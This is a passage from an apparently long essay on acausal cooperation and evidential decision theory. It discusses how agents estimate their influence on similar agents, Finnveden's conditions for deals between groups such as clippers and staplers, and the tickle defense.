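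Pooling also discards information. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods that combine only credences ignore the evidence behind them. Ann may have studied hundreds of programs like C while Ben is relying on a hunch, and the average of their credences would be the same if Ben had studied the programs and Ann had the hunch.

Soto prefers to combine the methods that produced the numbers. In the version that needs less computation, Ann and Ben each run their own market, pick out the traders that have done best in it, and see how these would bet together. But a trader may have done well only because the other traders in its market were poor. The other version puts all the traders into a single market from the start, gives each the average of its two starting weights, and shows them everything that either Ann or Ben has seen. A trader that predicts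 badly then loses money to better ones. If the merged market runs for too long, it may compute what C does, which would destroy the influence it was supposed to measure.

This procedure is better than averaging because a method can gain influence by forecasting well. But the starting weights still matter where there is little evidence, and because the refunds remain, a rich trader can sustain a bad forecast about an act that the coalition never takes. The proposal is also meant for partners who can open their methods to each other, as Ann and Ben can to judge C. Alice can't do that with a stranger in another part of the universe.

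### Scoring methods across many cases

Soto's argument seems to prove too much. A doctor never sees how a treated patient would have done without the drug, yet she can find out whether the drug works by comparing many patients who took it with many who didn't. Perhaps Ann and Ben can test their methods in the same way. Suppose the methods cover 200 past decisions by other agents, who did a in 100 of them. Ann's method forecasts c in about 90 of the cases with a and about 30 of those without, while Ben's forecasts it in about 90 of each group. If c occurred in 88 of the cases with a and 33 of those without, Ann's method was far more accurate. Nobody will ever check one of her two forecasts about C, but her method's record is a reason to trust it.

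Soto accepts this. An agent doesn't yet know which act it will take, so it uses the same rules of thumb for all of them, and the rules gain or lose influence based on whichever case comes true. He calls this trusting generalization. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen outlines an agent that rewards traders for predicting what each possible act would lead to, but warns that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

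The comparison works only if both acts occur. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent that repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. One group of traders holds that, whatever the agent chooses, the big box is full with probability p, the agent's own probability of taking only that box, so their d is 0. Another group holds that the big box is full exactly when the agent takes it alone, so their d is 1. The table gives the payoffs each group expects.

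| Probability of taking one box | d = 0: one box | d = 0: both boxes | d = 1: one box | d = 1: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| Close to 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

In the top row, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1, as both groups expected. In the bottom row, it takes one box and gets $10, also as expected. In both rows, the groups disagree only about the act the agent doesn't take. In the middle row, they disagree about both acts, and the d = 1 group is right whichever one the agent takes. Traders who bet on d = 1 through contracts with refunds should then make money round after round. Refunds protect a wrong forecast about an act that never happens, but they also let a right forecast win once both acts happen. Without refunds, Demski thinks the learning may fail. If the d = 0 group dominates the market when the agent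 takes one box and finds $10, the group concludes that both boxes would have paid $11, and nothing ever corrects that conclusion.

The agent in this example sees its payoff, but Alice doesn't see what distant strangers do, so she would have to apply a method that has a good record on nearby agents. Suppose that under one method the link between two agents weakens gradually as their backgrounds diverge, while under another it disappears once they no longer share a biology. The two methods could make identical forecasts for every pair of humans, but for an alien one might give a d of 0.2 and the other 0, so Alice couldn't use a record of human choices to choose between them. Scoring across cases is therefore most useful for programs that often meet near-copies of themselves, and least useful for evidential cooperation in large worlds, where the agents who matter most are also the least like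 anyone in the record.

### Forced exploration

If agents don't take both acts often enough, a designer can use forced exploration, which makes an agent take every available act with at least some small probability. This works in Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, where the agent sometimes takes the 10, the rich trader loses its bets, and the agent soon takes the 10 nearly every time. Soto considers exploration the natural remedy for missed agreements too. If Alice cooperates at random and finds that Bob reciprocates, both can learn to keep cooperating.

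Demski notes that an agent that tries everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He thinks agents should experiment only when they judge the information worth the risk, so they would never test some of their beliefs.

Garrabrant's more serious objection is that an agent acting at random isn't acting for its usual reasons. An agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability who tries to predict its move and copy it. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent expects cooperation and doesn't foresee the occasional random defection. Each of these defections gets the agent a better result than cooperating would have, so it learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects as well. The agent never connects its own switch to defection with the opponent's, because its random moves were uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions.

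He also gives an example in which an agent takes either 5 or 10 points and earns up to 100 more, in proportion to the market's probability that it takes the 5. An agent that nearly always took the 5 would earn about 105 points a round, and one that nearly always took the 10 would earn about 10. But the market sets its probability before it can know whether the agent will explore, so within any round taking the 10 is worth 5 points more, and the agent learns to take it. Exploration has correctly measured the d of a random act, which is 0, but not the d of a deliberate act, which is what Alice wants to know.

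Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related limit for value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience how much reward to expect from each act. Such a program can settle on a policy only if every act in it is optimal given that the program follows that policy. If the opponent predicts the program's policy but not its individual moves, a program that had settled on cooperating would gain by defecting, so it can't settle on cooperation.

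*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) requires rational agents to test every hypothesis they can compute efficiently, infinitely often, and to follow those whose predictions of high reward come true. It proves a folk theorem for games between such agents, meaning a result that many different outcomes can be stable, so even endless testing needn't lead all rational agents to the same behavior.

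### Selection through gains from cooperation

Agents who manage to cooperate do better than those who don't. Over time, this might create selection pressure in favor of agents whose conditionals let them cooperate, even if no observation tests those conditionals directly. Soto objects that this pressure comes mostly from dealings between agents who can affect each other, and that habits of thought that work there may not work between agents who can't.

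For evidential cooperation in large worlds, selection may even favor a low d. Suppose that the agents on one planet differ in their d for distant strangers. Those with a high d give up resources to serve the strangers' values, while their neighbors with a low d keep their resources. If the strangers do likewise, the benefit arises elsewhere in the universe and does not help the givers survive or multiply.

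Soto still expects a fair amount of agreement among very capable agents. A small set of methods may predict mathematics so efficiently that all such agents discover them, in which case the agents' conditionals would mostly match. He thinks that many beliefs, such as the belief that a near-copy will do what one does, already face strong selection of this kind. But the number of ways in which programs can interact grows exponentially with their complexity, and agents' experience may not grow as fast, so each conditional would rest on less and less evidence. Assuming that coordination is all they want, he gives superintelligent agents a 20% chance of failing to coordinate for this reason. That figure is an intuition, but it shows that he doesn't think subjectivity makes acausal cooperation hopeless.

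### Hard to learn, dependent on priors, or without a fact

The arguments above support three separate claims to very different degrees: that conditionals are hard to learn, that they depend on an agent's priors, and that no fact makes them right or wrong.

Garrabrant's example of the rich trader shows only that conditionals can be hard to learn. The description of the problem makes clear that the 10 pays 1, so there is a truth that the market fails to learn. Exploration, more cases and merged methods are all sensible responses, and each works in some circumstances.

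Dependence on priors is a stronger claim, but most probabilities depend on priors when evidence is scarce. Some philosophers hold that rationality leaves priors almost entirely free. De Canson's *Why Subjectivism?* examines a view on which agents ought to be logically omniscient and are subject to no further norm. Soto can't use exactly this view, because a logically omniscient Alice would know what both programs output, leaving no logical uncertainty for d to measure.

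Demski's position is closer to Soto's. He compares counterfactuals, or beliefs about what would happen if an agent acted, with beliefs in general. Probability theory made progress when people stopped asking which beliefs are objectively correct and looked for rules of coherence, and he suggests doing the same for counterfactuals. He argues that an agent is open to a sure loss if what she expects *would* happen if she acted differs from what she expects *given* that she acts. This requires her counterfactuals to match her conditionals but doesn't determine what the conditionals should be. Soto claims more than that people start from different priors. On most questions, evidence eventually leads people to agree, but he doubts that it will on this one.

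Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a stronger view, counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The agent takes one series of acts and makes one series of observations, and other possibilities exist only in the sense that it doesn't yet know what it will do. Taylor once held this view but became dissatisfied with it because it makes judgments relative to the observer. An observer who can compute more than the agent may already know what the agent will do. That observer no longer sees the agent's alternatives as possible, and so has trouble saying whether the agent chose well. Taylor came to prefer the view that an agent who had acted differently would have had different source code.

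Nonrealism doesn't imply that every value of d is equally good. EDT uses conditional credences, which can be better or worse founded even if there are no facts about what would have happened. For an exact copy with the same input, for example, a d of 0.2 would be a mistake. For near-copies, there can be facts about how often such pairs match when one cooperates and how often they match when one defects, so Alice's estimate can be more or less accurate.

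Alice and Bob belong to many populations of pairs. The frequencies might correspond to a d of 0.05 among all pairs of people who have heard of the prisoner's dilemma, and to 0.6 among pairs who have read the same arguments and found them convincing. Each figure would be correct for its own population. The usual advice is to use the narrowest population that fits everything one knows, but Alice knows so much about herself that this population may contain only one pair.

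## Which description of the act to condition on

How often two agents match and the value of d both depend partly on how one describes what the agents do. When Alice pays a dollar in the $1-for-$3 game, she also acts on some argument or feeling, follows some rule and presses some button. These descriptions can all be true of the same act, but some may be better evidence about Bob than others.

In an invented example, Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that she will cooperate because an argument about acausal influence convinces her, a 30% chance that she will cooperate out of kindness, and a 40% chance that she will defect. Bob knows the same argument and tends to judge arguments as she does, but his kindness has little to do with hers. Her credence that Bob will cooperate is 0.8 if she cooperates because of the argument, 0.4 if she cooperates out of kindness, and 0.3 if she defects.

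| What Alice supposes she does | Probability that Bob cooperates | d, compared with defecting | Her gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, for whatever reason | 0.6 | 0.3 | −$0.10 |
| Cooperates because of the argument | 0.8 | 0.5 | +$0.50 |
| Cooperates out of kindness | 0.4 | 0.1 | −$0.70 |

The figure of 0.6 is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, because Alice thinks the two motives are equally likely. In this game she should pay if d is above 1/3. Under EDT, she should therefore keep her dollar if her option is "cooperate", and pay if it is "cooperate because of the argument". All the figures follow from the same credences, so she can't choose between the two descriptions by checking her arithmetic.

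The figure for bare cooperation also depends on how often she cooperates out of kindness. If the argument accounted for 90% of her cooperation instead of half, d would be 0.46 and she should pay. It seems odd that the case for acting on an argument depends on how often she would have done the same thing for an unrelated reason, which counts in favor of the finer description.

But a finer description isn't always more useful for choosing. A description has to pick out something Alice could decide to do, given what she knows. She can't decide to find an argument convincing, for example, though she can decide to pay. "Do whatever Bob does" would give her a d of 1, but she can't carry it out because she doesn't know what Bob does.

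### Influence that an agent can use

In the example, the argument gives Alice more influence than bare cooperation does. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), expect that the opposite may often be true, and that an agent may be able to use only a small fraction of her total influence. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. An agent can use her influence only by thinking about it and acting on what she concludes. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway.
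2. Her influence on another agent comes from similarities in how they decide.
3. Once she acts on reasoning about influence, she no longer decides in the same way as people who have never considered it.
4. The part of her thinking that concerns influence can plausibly affect only the corresponding part of someone else's.

She can therefore use her influence to cooperate only with agents who also take acausal influence seriously. Nguyen and Aldred call this usable part her "relevant" acausal influence.

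Suppose a thousand distant people are deciding whether to donate to a good cause, and only ten of them have thought about acausal influence. If Alice donates out of kindness, her donation might raise the probability of donating by 0.2 for each of the other 990, or 198 more donors in expectation. If she donates because of an argument about influence, it might raise the probability by 0.5 for each of the ten and leave the 990 unchanged, for an expected gain of only five donors. She can't gain those 198 donors by reasoning that her donation would be evidence of theirs, because a donation made for that reason isn't evidence about people who give out of kindness.

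This applies Oesterheld's point about reasons to reasoning about influence itself. It also shows why a record of how often people match may mislead an agent who wants to exploit the pattern, because most of the people in the record weren't trying to exploit it.

The fourth step may be too strict, though. An argument about influence would be unlikely to make Alice donate unless she also cared about the cause, could spare the money and was willing to act on an unusual idea. If she was unsure of any of this beforehand, her donation is some evidence about people like her who give for ordinary reasons. A d of 0.01 for each of the 990 would add about ten donors, about twice the number added by the ten people who know the argument. Even if her usable influence is much smaller than her total influence, most of it could therefore come from people who have never heard of the argument.

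Evidential cooperation in large worlds loses less from this restriction than ordinary generosity does, because the agents the restriction excludes were unlikely to serve distant strangers' values anyway.

### What counts as the matching act

Alice's d also depends on which of Bob's acts she treats as the counterpart of her own. The counterpart is usually obvious in a symmetric game. In the game of chicken, which Buhler's essay uses, two drivers head straight for each other and each must decide whether to swerve. If the drivers are perfect copies, one driver's swerving is evidence that the other swerves too.

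When two agents want different things, the obvious counterpart to one agent's act can be the wrong one. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden describes a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or work on something both factions value, such as preventing a catastrophe. On a distant planet, a supporter of B faces the same choice with the factions reversed. If the first supporter describes her options as "support A" and "work for the common good", the distant supporter has no counterpart to the first option, since he was never going to support A. If she instead describes that option as "support my own faction", he has the same option. Her choosing the common good is then evidence that he does too, so A loses a little influence on her planet and gains a little on his.

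Nguyen and Aldred do something similar with three agents who know that they think very much alike. Agent A can clap her hands or do nothing, and the others have different options. No two of them can benefit each other, but A can describe her choice as one between giving money and keeping it, and expect the others to describe theirs the same way. If each gives to the next in a circle, everyone can gain, so an agent doesn't have to find the particular stranger who can repay her.

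However, redescribing Bob's act can't create influence. Alice cares whether she receives his money. Suppose Bob pays by pressing his left button and Alice pays by pressing her right one. Her pressing right may be evidence that he also presses right, which would mean he keeps his money. To apply EDT, Alice needs the probability of each thing Bob might do that affects what she cares about, conditional on each of her own acts. If she has no better evidence, she can guess these probabilities by treating one of Bob's possible acts as the match for hers.

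The other agent may also have no matching act. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* sets its estimate of humanity's influence on a civilization to zero if that civilization has no analogous action to take. For example, a civilization that can't affect anyone else's values has no way to reciprocate, however similar its members are to us.

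### Choosing a procedure instead of an act

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden tries to find an act that very different agents could all perform. He uses "action" broadly enough to include thinking a certain thought or deciding by a certain algorithm. For example, Alice might resolve to be more inclined to help other value systems if she may be correlated with their supporters, or to avoid doing those value systems serious harm. An agent in a completely different situation could make the same resolution, though neither could work out from it how much to give up.

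He therefore suggests a more general procedure. Alice considers everyone who is trying to decide what to do and looks for a joint policy, which recommends an act to each of them. The policy has to meet these conditions:

1. Alice expects her values to fare better if she follows the procedure than if she simply pursues them. The gain comes from making it more probable that others do their part, so she has to estimate her influence on them.
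2. Every other participant also expects to do better by following the procedure. Alice therefore has to estimate how much influence they think they have on her and on one another.
3. The policy is easy to settle on without communication. It should share the gains fairly, and no other policy should be better for everyone. It should also either be a natural choice or still work if others arrive at a slightly different policy.

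Alice then does whatever the policy recommends. But she conditions on following the procedure, and the recommended act is only a consequence of that. Bob may follow the same procedure and do something that looks nothing like what she does.

Finnveden thinks this description could give a high d because the case for the procedure doesn't involve Alice's circumstances. She departs from pursuing her own values only when she expects to gain by it, and an agent anywhere else could reason the same way. If nobody has any influence on anyone, everyone following the policy just pursues their own values.

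Still, an argument that applies to many agents may occur to only a few of them. If Alice is sure that only 1% of distant agents will ever consider anything like this procedure, her average d over all of them can't exceed 0.01. The procedure also takes everyone's influence as an input. It identifies others following it as the event to assess, but Alice still has to judge how much more probable that event is if she follows the procedure herself.

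### Deals between two agents

Finnveden uses the agents' estimates to derive a condition for when a deal is possible. He starts with a game in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each must choose without seeing what the other does, and each has a d of 0.5.

Suppose the policy tells Bob to transfer t dollars. Alice expects to gain 0.5 × t − $1 by following it, and Bob expects to gain $2.50 − t, so both expect to be better off if t is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests about $2.33 as the natural choice, since each then expects to gain about $0.17.

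In the general case, Alice loses lA and Bob gains gB if Alice does her part of the deal, and Bob loses lB and Alice gains gA if Bob does his. Let dAB be Alice's influence on Bob according to her credences, and dBA be Bob's influence on Alice according to his. Bob can scale his part by any positive number k, which multiplies his loss and Alice's gain by k.

- Alice gains if k × dAB × gA > lA, so k has to be above lA / (dAB × gA).
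- Bob gains if dBA × gB > k × lB, so k has to be below (dBA × gB) / lB.

Some k meets both requirements exactly when the lower limit is below the upper one. After rearranging, this becomes:

(dAB × dBA) × (gA × gB) / (lA × lB) > 1

In the game above, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, so a deal exists. A deal would also exist if Alice had a d of 0.3 and Bob a d of 0.9, since the left side would be 1.35. Alice would need more than $3.33 from Bob, and Bob would be willing to pay up to $4.50. An agent with a lot of influence can make up for a partner with little if one of them can adjust their contribution. If both contributions are fixed, a large enough product doesn't guarantee a deal, because Alice and Bob must each gain at those amounts.

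### Deals between large groups

Finnveden applies the formula to Alice, who wants only paperclips, and Bob, who wants only staples. In Alice's world, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. In Bob's, both cost $6. Alice can give up one paperclip to make six staples, and Bob can give up one staple to make one paperclip, so gB is 6 and the other three quantities are 1. If each has a d of 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, far too low for a deal.

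He then supposes that the universe contains a huge number of agents in Alice's position, the clippers, and a huge number in Bob's, the staplers. Each agent has an influence of 0.2 on every other member of its own group and 0.1 on every member of the other group. The paperclips Alice herself gives up by cooperating are now negligible. Her cooperation reduces the number of paperclips mainly by making other clippers more likely to give them up too.

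Let nA and nB be the number of clippers and staplers, dAA a clipper's influence on other clippers, and dBB a stapler's influence on other staplers. Then:

- The deal is good for the clippers if nB × dAB × k × gA > nA × dAA × lA.
- It is good for the staplers if nA × dBA × gB > nB × dBB × k × lB.

Multiplying the left sides together and the right sides together cancels k and both group sizes. A suitable k therefore exists when:

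(dAB × dBA) / (dAA × dBB) × (gA × gB) / (lA × lB) > 1

For the clippers and staplers, this comes to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so they can make a deal even though Alice and Bob couldn't make one alone.

Suppose there are a million of each, and each stapler gives up 2.5 staples for every paperclip that a clipper gives up. Alice's following the procedure is evidence that 100,000 more staplers cooperate, making 250,000 paperclips, and that 200,000 more clippers cooperate, giving up 200,000 paperclips. She expects a net gain of 50,000 paperclips. Bob expects to gain 600,000 staples from the clippers and lose 500,000 from the staplers, for a net gain of 100,000. Any k between 2 and 3 would leave both better off.

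The group sizes cancel because each member of the larger group can give proportionally less. If there were ten times as many staplers, each would give a tenth as much, and k would have to be between 0.2 and 0.3.

The deal fails for the two lone agents because each is certain to lose what it gives up by cooperating. Finnveden notes that his formula also covers small groups if dAA and dBB are average influences that include the agent's influence on itself, which is 1. A lone clipper's average is then 1, and the product is 0.06 again. As the groups grow, the average falls toward 0.2. The product is about 0.98 with 17 agents on each side and just over 1 with 18, so in this case a world with 36 agents is already "large". But if all clippers acted exactly like one another, and so did all staplers, the product would stay at 0.06 in a universe of any size.

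### Why the ratios matter

Influence enters the formula as the product of two ratios, dAB/dAA and dBA/dBB. Each divides an agent's influence on the other group by its influence on its own group. If Alice learns that her influence on both groups is a tenth of what she thought, her ratio stays the same, so a deal that was possible before is still possible.

This also reduces the damage if few agents think about influence or anything like Finnveden's procedure. The rarity of such agents lowers d everywhere, but if they are equally rare among clippers and staplers, the ratios stay the same. A difference that affects only one ratio is more serious. DiGiovanni expects agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values, which would make both ratios small.

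The ratios can be smaller when the possible gains are larger. With a ratio of 0.5 on each side, the product is 0.25, so (gA × gB) / (lA × lB) has to exceed 4. With a ratio of 0.1 on each side, it has to exceed 100, which holds, for instance, if each side can provide the other with more than ten times what it gives up.

One can also pair the terms as dBA/dAA and dAB/dBB. The first ratio compares the staplers' influence on clippers with the clippers' influence on one another, and the second compares the clippers' influence on staplers with the staplers' influence on one another. Either ratio may exceed 1 if the groups disagree about decision theory. Suppose the clippers assign twice as much influence to every choice as the staplers do, with a dAB of 0.2 and a dAA of 0.4, while the staplers keep a dBA of 0.1 and a dBB of 0.2. Then dBA/dAA falls to 0.25 and dAB/dBB rises to 1, but their product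 is still 0.25. Finnveden thinks the whole product of influences should be below 1 in any reasonable situation, but he hasn't worked out what the agents would have to believe to guarantee this.

The absolute level of influence does matter if it is so low that an agent's own sacrifice is no longer negligible. In a model by Nguyen and Aldred, there are a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can either spend $1 on its own values or cooperate by having $3 spread evenly over everyone's. Your influence is 0.002 on agents who share your values and 0.001 on the rest. You expect about $30 for your values if you cooperate and $21 if you don't. If both influences were ten times smaller, the figures would be about $3.06 and $3.00, so cooperating would barely be worthwhile. If they were a hundred times smaller, you would expect $0.33 from cooperating and $1.20 from spending the $1 on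 your own values. In a much larger universe, influence could fall much further before cooperating stopped being worthwhile.

The group sizes cancel only if everyone agrees on them. In the paperclip case, suppose the clippers think they outnumber the staplers two to one, while the staplers think the groups are equal. The clippers then want more than four paperclips for each one they give up, but the staplers will give fewer than three, so they can't make a deal. Finnveden points out that such disagreements could arise naturally, because agents who treat their own existence as evidence may each conclude that their own kind is more common. He also assumes in his derivation that all members of a group have the same influence and stand to lose and gain the same amounts, and that all this is common knowledge. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive considerable variation and uncertainty,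 but expects fair deals to be harder to find.

The number of agents who share a value does affect whether it is worth promoting. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden weights each value by how many agents share it, adjusted for their power, and by one's average correlation with them. Suppose that ten times as many agents share someone's idea of suffering as share her idea of a good future, but that she correlates with them half as much. This would multiply the value of work against suffering, relative to work toward that future, by five.

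### What the alternative is

Since d is a difference, it also depends on how one describes the act Alice would otherwise perform. To extend the invented example, suppose that in half of the cases where she defects, she has considered the argument and rejected it, and Bob cooperates with probability 0.1. In the other half, she has never considered it, and he cooperates with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.3. Cooperating because of the argument has a d of 0.7 compared with rejecting it, but only 0.3 compared with never having considered it. At a threshold of 1/3, she should pay in the first comparison and keep her dollar in the second. But once she is considering the argument, never having considered it is no longer an option.

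Finnveden compares following his procedure with "naively" pursuing one's own values, which means ignoring acausal reasons to cooperate. He acknowledges that this may be the wrong comparison, because people could also look for a different cooperative scheme that suits them better. He shows the problem with a game for three players, here called Alice, Bob and Carol, each of whom has a button:

- Alice's button takes $1 from her and $1 from Carol, and gives Bob $3.
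- Bob's button takes $1 from him and $1 from Carol, and gives Alice $3.
- Carol's button takes $1 from her and gives Alice and Bob $1 each.

They can also transfer money to one another. The table shows what each player ends up with.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alice and Bob press | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| All three press | $3 | $3 | −$3 |
| All three press, and Alice and Bob each give Carol $2 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
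| All three press, and Alice and Bob each give Carol $0.75 | $2.25 | $2.25 | −$1.50 |

If the players follow the procedure exactly, everyone must end up with more than $0, for example $1 each. But Alice can reason that if she cooperates with Bob and ignores Carol, Bob will probably do the same, which gets her $2. Bob can reason the same way. To keep them both in a three-way deal, Carol would have to leave them at least $2 each, and she won't accept less than $0 herself if the alternative is that nobody cooperates. The deal would therefore need at least $4, but the three of them produce only $3 when they all press. So Finnveden thinks Alice and Bob are more likely to leave Carol out, unless the game is part of a wider setting in which treating people fairly matters.

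Carol might still have a reason to help. If she expects Alice and Bob to cooperate with each other whatever she does, she expects to lose $2 if she doesn't help. Pressing the button might then be evidence that they will compensate her, which would cut her loss to $1.50. This reasoning works only if she compares helping with being left out. Finnveden doesn't know how to build that comparison into a general procedure, or whether Carol's expectation would be reasonable.

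He raises two further doubts about how the procedure would work in practice. First, people who can only guess at each other's beliefs, and at each other's beliefs about beliefs, may not reach compatible policies. Second, someone's rough, good-faith attempt at the procedure may not be evidence that a more capable agent follows a better version of it, because that agent might, on reflection, change the procedure so much that following it is no longer the same act in any useful sense.

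### Human choices and AI choices

This approach is hard to apply to human choices and those of distant AIs, because the agents and their options both differ so much. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden asks whether humans have acausal reasons to serve the values of distant AIs whose goals turned out very different from what their makers intended. He considers this more speculative than the same question about evolved aliens. Such aliens probably resemble us more than AIs do, both in their minds and in the decisions they face. He is unsure whether human choices are evidence about such AIs at all, and would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give a random AI's values more than half the weight we give our own.

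A more abstract description helps with only one of these differences. A person deciding where to donate and an AI deciding what to do with a galaxy have no concrete options in common, but both could decide whether to follow a procedure for cooperating with agents who have other values. Sharing that option doesn't make them likely to assess it in the same way. If the AI's training leads it to judge arguments for the procedure by very different standards, a person's decision to follow it may be little evidence about the AI's decision.

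Even among humans, it is hard to say how much a person's choice is evidence about the choices of people with other values. Finnveden considers people who mainly want to bring about a very good future and people who mainly want to prevent terrible ones. The argument for cooperating is almost the same for both groups, which suggests that one person's choice is about equally good evidence about either. But her choice may be especially good evidence about people who closely resemble her, and shared values may be part of that resemblance. Weighing both considerations, he feels that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. He gives no corresponding figure for AIs.

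In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden mentions a case in which a human could have more influence on the average AI than on the average human. Suppose that 1% of humans and 50% of AIs follow EDT, and that each EDT agent has a d of 0.1 for every other EDT agent and 0 for everyone else. A human who follows EDT then has an average influence of 0.05 on AIs but only 0.001 on humans, a ratio of 50. But an AI that follows EDT has the same averages, so the ratio of its influence on humans to its influence on AIs is 1/50, and the product of the two ratios is 1. If the d between a human and an AI who both follow EDT is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the product falls to 0.04, and a deal requires (gA × gB) / (lA × lB) to exceed 25. The proportion of each population that follows EDT cancels out, so the product depends only on how much weaker the link is between a human and an AI who follow EDT than between two such agents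 of the same kind.

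## Whether knowing one's own reasons removes the correlation

Alice often knows something about her motives before she acts. If she can already tell that she feels generous today, and Bob resembles her only in how generous he is, she has learned all she can about him from herself. Paying or keeping her dollar then gives her no further evidence about him, so her d is zero. Philosophers first used this argument to defend EDT in cases that don't involve similar agents. If it applied to similar agents too, anyone who knew her own mind well enough would have no acausal influence.

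### The tickle defense

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent believes that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but that a gene (in some versions, a lesion) causes both smoking and cancer by separate routes. She slightly prefers to smoke and strongly prefers not to get cancer. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, since refraining can't protect her. But smoking seems to be evidence that she has the gene, so EDT appears to tell her to refrain.

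According to the **tickle defense**, the gene most plausibly makes people smoke by giving them an urge to. An agent who can feel this urge, or "tickle", already has evidence that they have the gene, and choosing to smoke gives them no further evidence.

Suppose half of all people have the gene. The urge affects 90% of people with the gene and 10% of people without it. Of those who feel the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those who don't, and the gene makes no further difference. The probability of having the gene is then 74% for a smoker and 26% for a nonsmoker. But for an agent who knows that she feels the urge:

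P(gene | she smokes, urge) = P(gene | she doesn't smoke, urge) = 0.90

If she knows that she doesn't feel it, both probabilities are 0.10. The urge *screens off* the correlation: once she knows whether she has it, smoking and the gene are no longer evidence about each other. EDT then tells her to smoke. If K is everything Alice knows about her own beliefs and desires, the corresponding claim about Bob is:

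P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates, K) = P(Bob cooperates | Alice defects, K)

When this equation holds, d is zero.

Ellery Eells gave the defense a general form in 1982. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), one of its key ideas is that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her rational deliberation, and that she knows this. A gene can then influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and if she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Eells also assumed that a common cause and its effects form a "conjunctive fork", meaning that the effects are independent of each other once the cause is held fixed. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) drop this assumption and say that the defense depends on the nature of rational deliberation, not of causality.

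Arif Ahmed endorses the tickle defense in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which argues for EDT. His version assumes that the unwelcome condition causes the act only through the agent's current beliefs and desires, and that she knows enough about these for the act to give her no further evidence of the condition. Ahmed uses the defense to reject most of the supposedly realistic cases in which EDT and CDT disagree. Schwarz notes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on the book, that the only ones Ahmed accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players may be alike in how they reason or carry out their decisions, as well as in what they want beforehand, so a player who knows her own desires may still learn something about the other player from her choice.

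Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't require the agent to know her desires. Suppose that, according to EDT, she shouldn't smoke. She knows that smoking would be bad news, and that if she refrains, it will be for that reason. Refraining then shows her only that she acts on such news. This may be a sign that she follows EDT, but not that she lacks the gene, so smoking wasn't bad news.

The same argument removes the correlation with a gene but not the correlation between two followers of EDT in a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice cooperates because her cooperation would be good news about Bob, she learns that she acts on such news. This is evidence about Bob if he may be the same kind of reasoner.

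### When motives are hidden

Schwarz doubts that a rational agent must know what she wants. She can maximize expected utility relative to her actual beliefs and desires without being able to report them. He describes a variant in which the gene produces a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it. If she refrains from smoking, she can be confident that she lacks it, so under EDT she should refrain.

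Schwarz presents this as a difficulty for EDT, but motives hidden from the agent also preserve her acausal influence. If Alice doesn't know how much she cares about strangers, she may learn this from whether she pays. If Bob had a similar upbringing, what she learns about herself is also evidence about him.

Knowing one's own leaning can remove the correlation. In the earlier example, two versions of Alice share a leaning toward or against paying, and mood reverses it 20% of the time, which gave her a d of 0.36. If she can tell that she leans toward paying, the other version pays with probability 80% whatever she does, so her d falls to zero, and under EDT she should keep her dollar.

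Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal an unknown desire, because the agent learns what she wants as she becomes confident that she will smoke. Schwarz replies that this can't remove the correlation before she decides. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. If she is certain, smoking is no longer news, but she has already made up her mind, and EDT can't assign an expected utility to not smoking.

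### Knowing the inputs but not the result

Alice may know all her beliefs and desires and still not know what she will decide. Suppose she and Bob must each do a long calculation to find out whether paying is worthwhile, and each will act on their own result. They use the same method and figures, but each has a 10% chance of making a slip that reverses the answer. Before Alice starts, she thinks the correct answer is equally likely to be "pay" or "keep". The table shows her credences before she starts and after she gets the answer "pay" and becomes certain she will act on it.

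| | Before she starts | After she gets "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Alice pays, Bob keeps | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Alice keeps, Bob pays | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both keep | 0.41 | 0 |

Before she starts, the probability that Bob pays is 0.41/0.50 = 82% if she pays and 0.09/0.50 = 18% if she keeps her dollar. The difference, her d, is 0.64, and she expects to gain $0.92 by paying. Introspection doesn't change this, because she already knows the method, the figures and her own aims. Her choice is correlated with Bob's because both depend on the correct answer, which she can't discover by examining her feelings.

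But a friend who had already done the calculation could tell Alice the answer. If the friend is reliable and says "pay", Bob pays with probability 90% whether or not Alice does, so her d is zero. The correct answer screens off their choices from each other, as the urge screened off smoking from the gene.

If Alice finishes the calculation herself and is certain that she will pay, she still thinks Bob pays with probability 82%. But the probability that he pays if she keeps her dollar is now 0/0, so d is undefined rather than zero.

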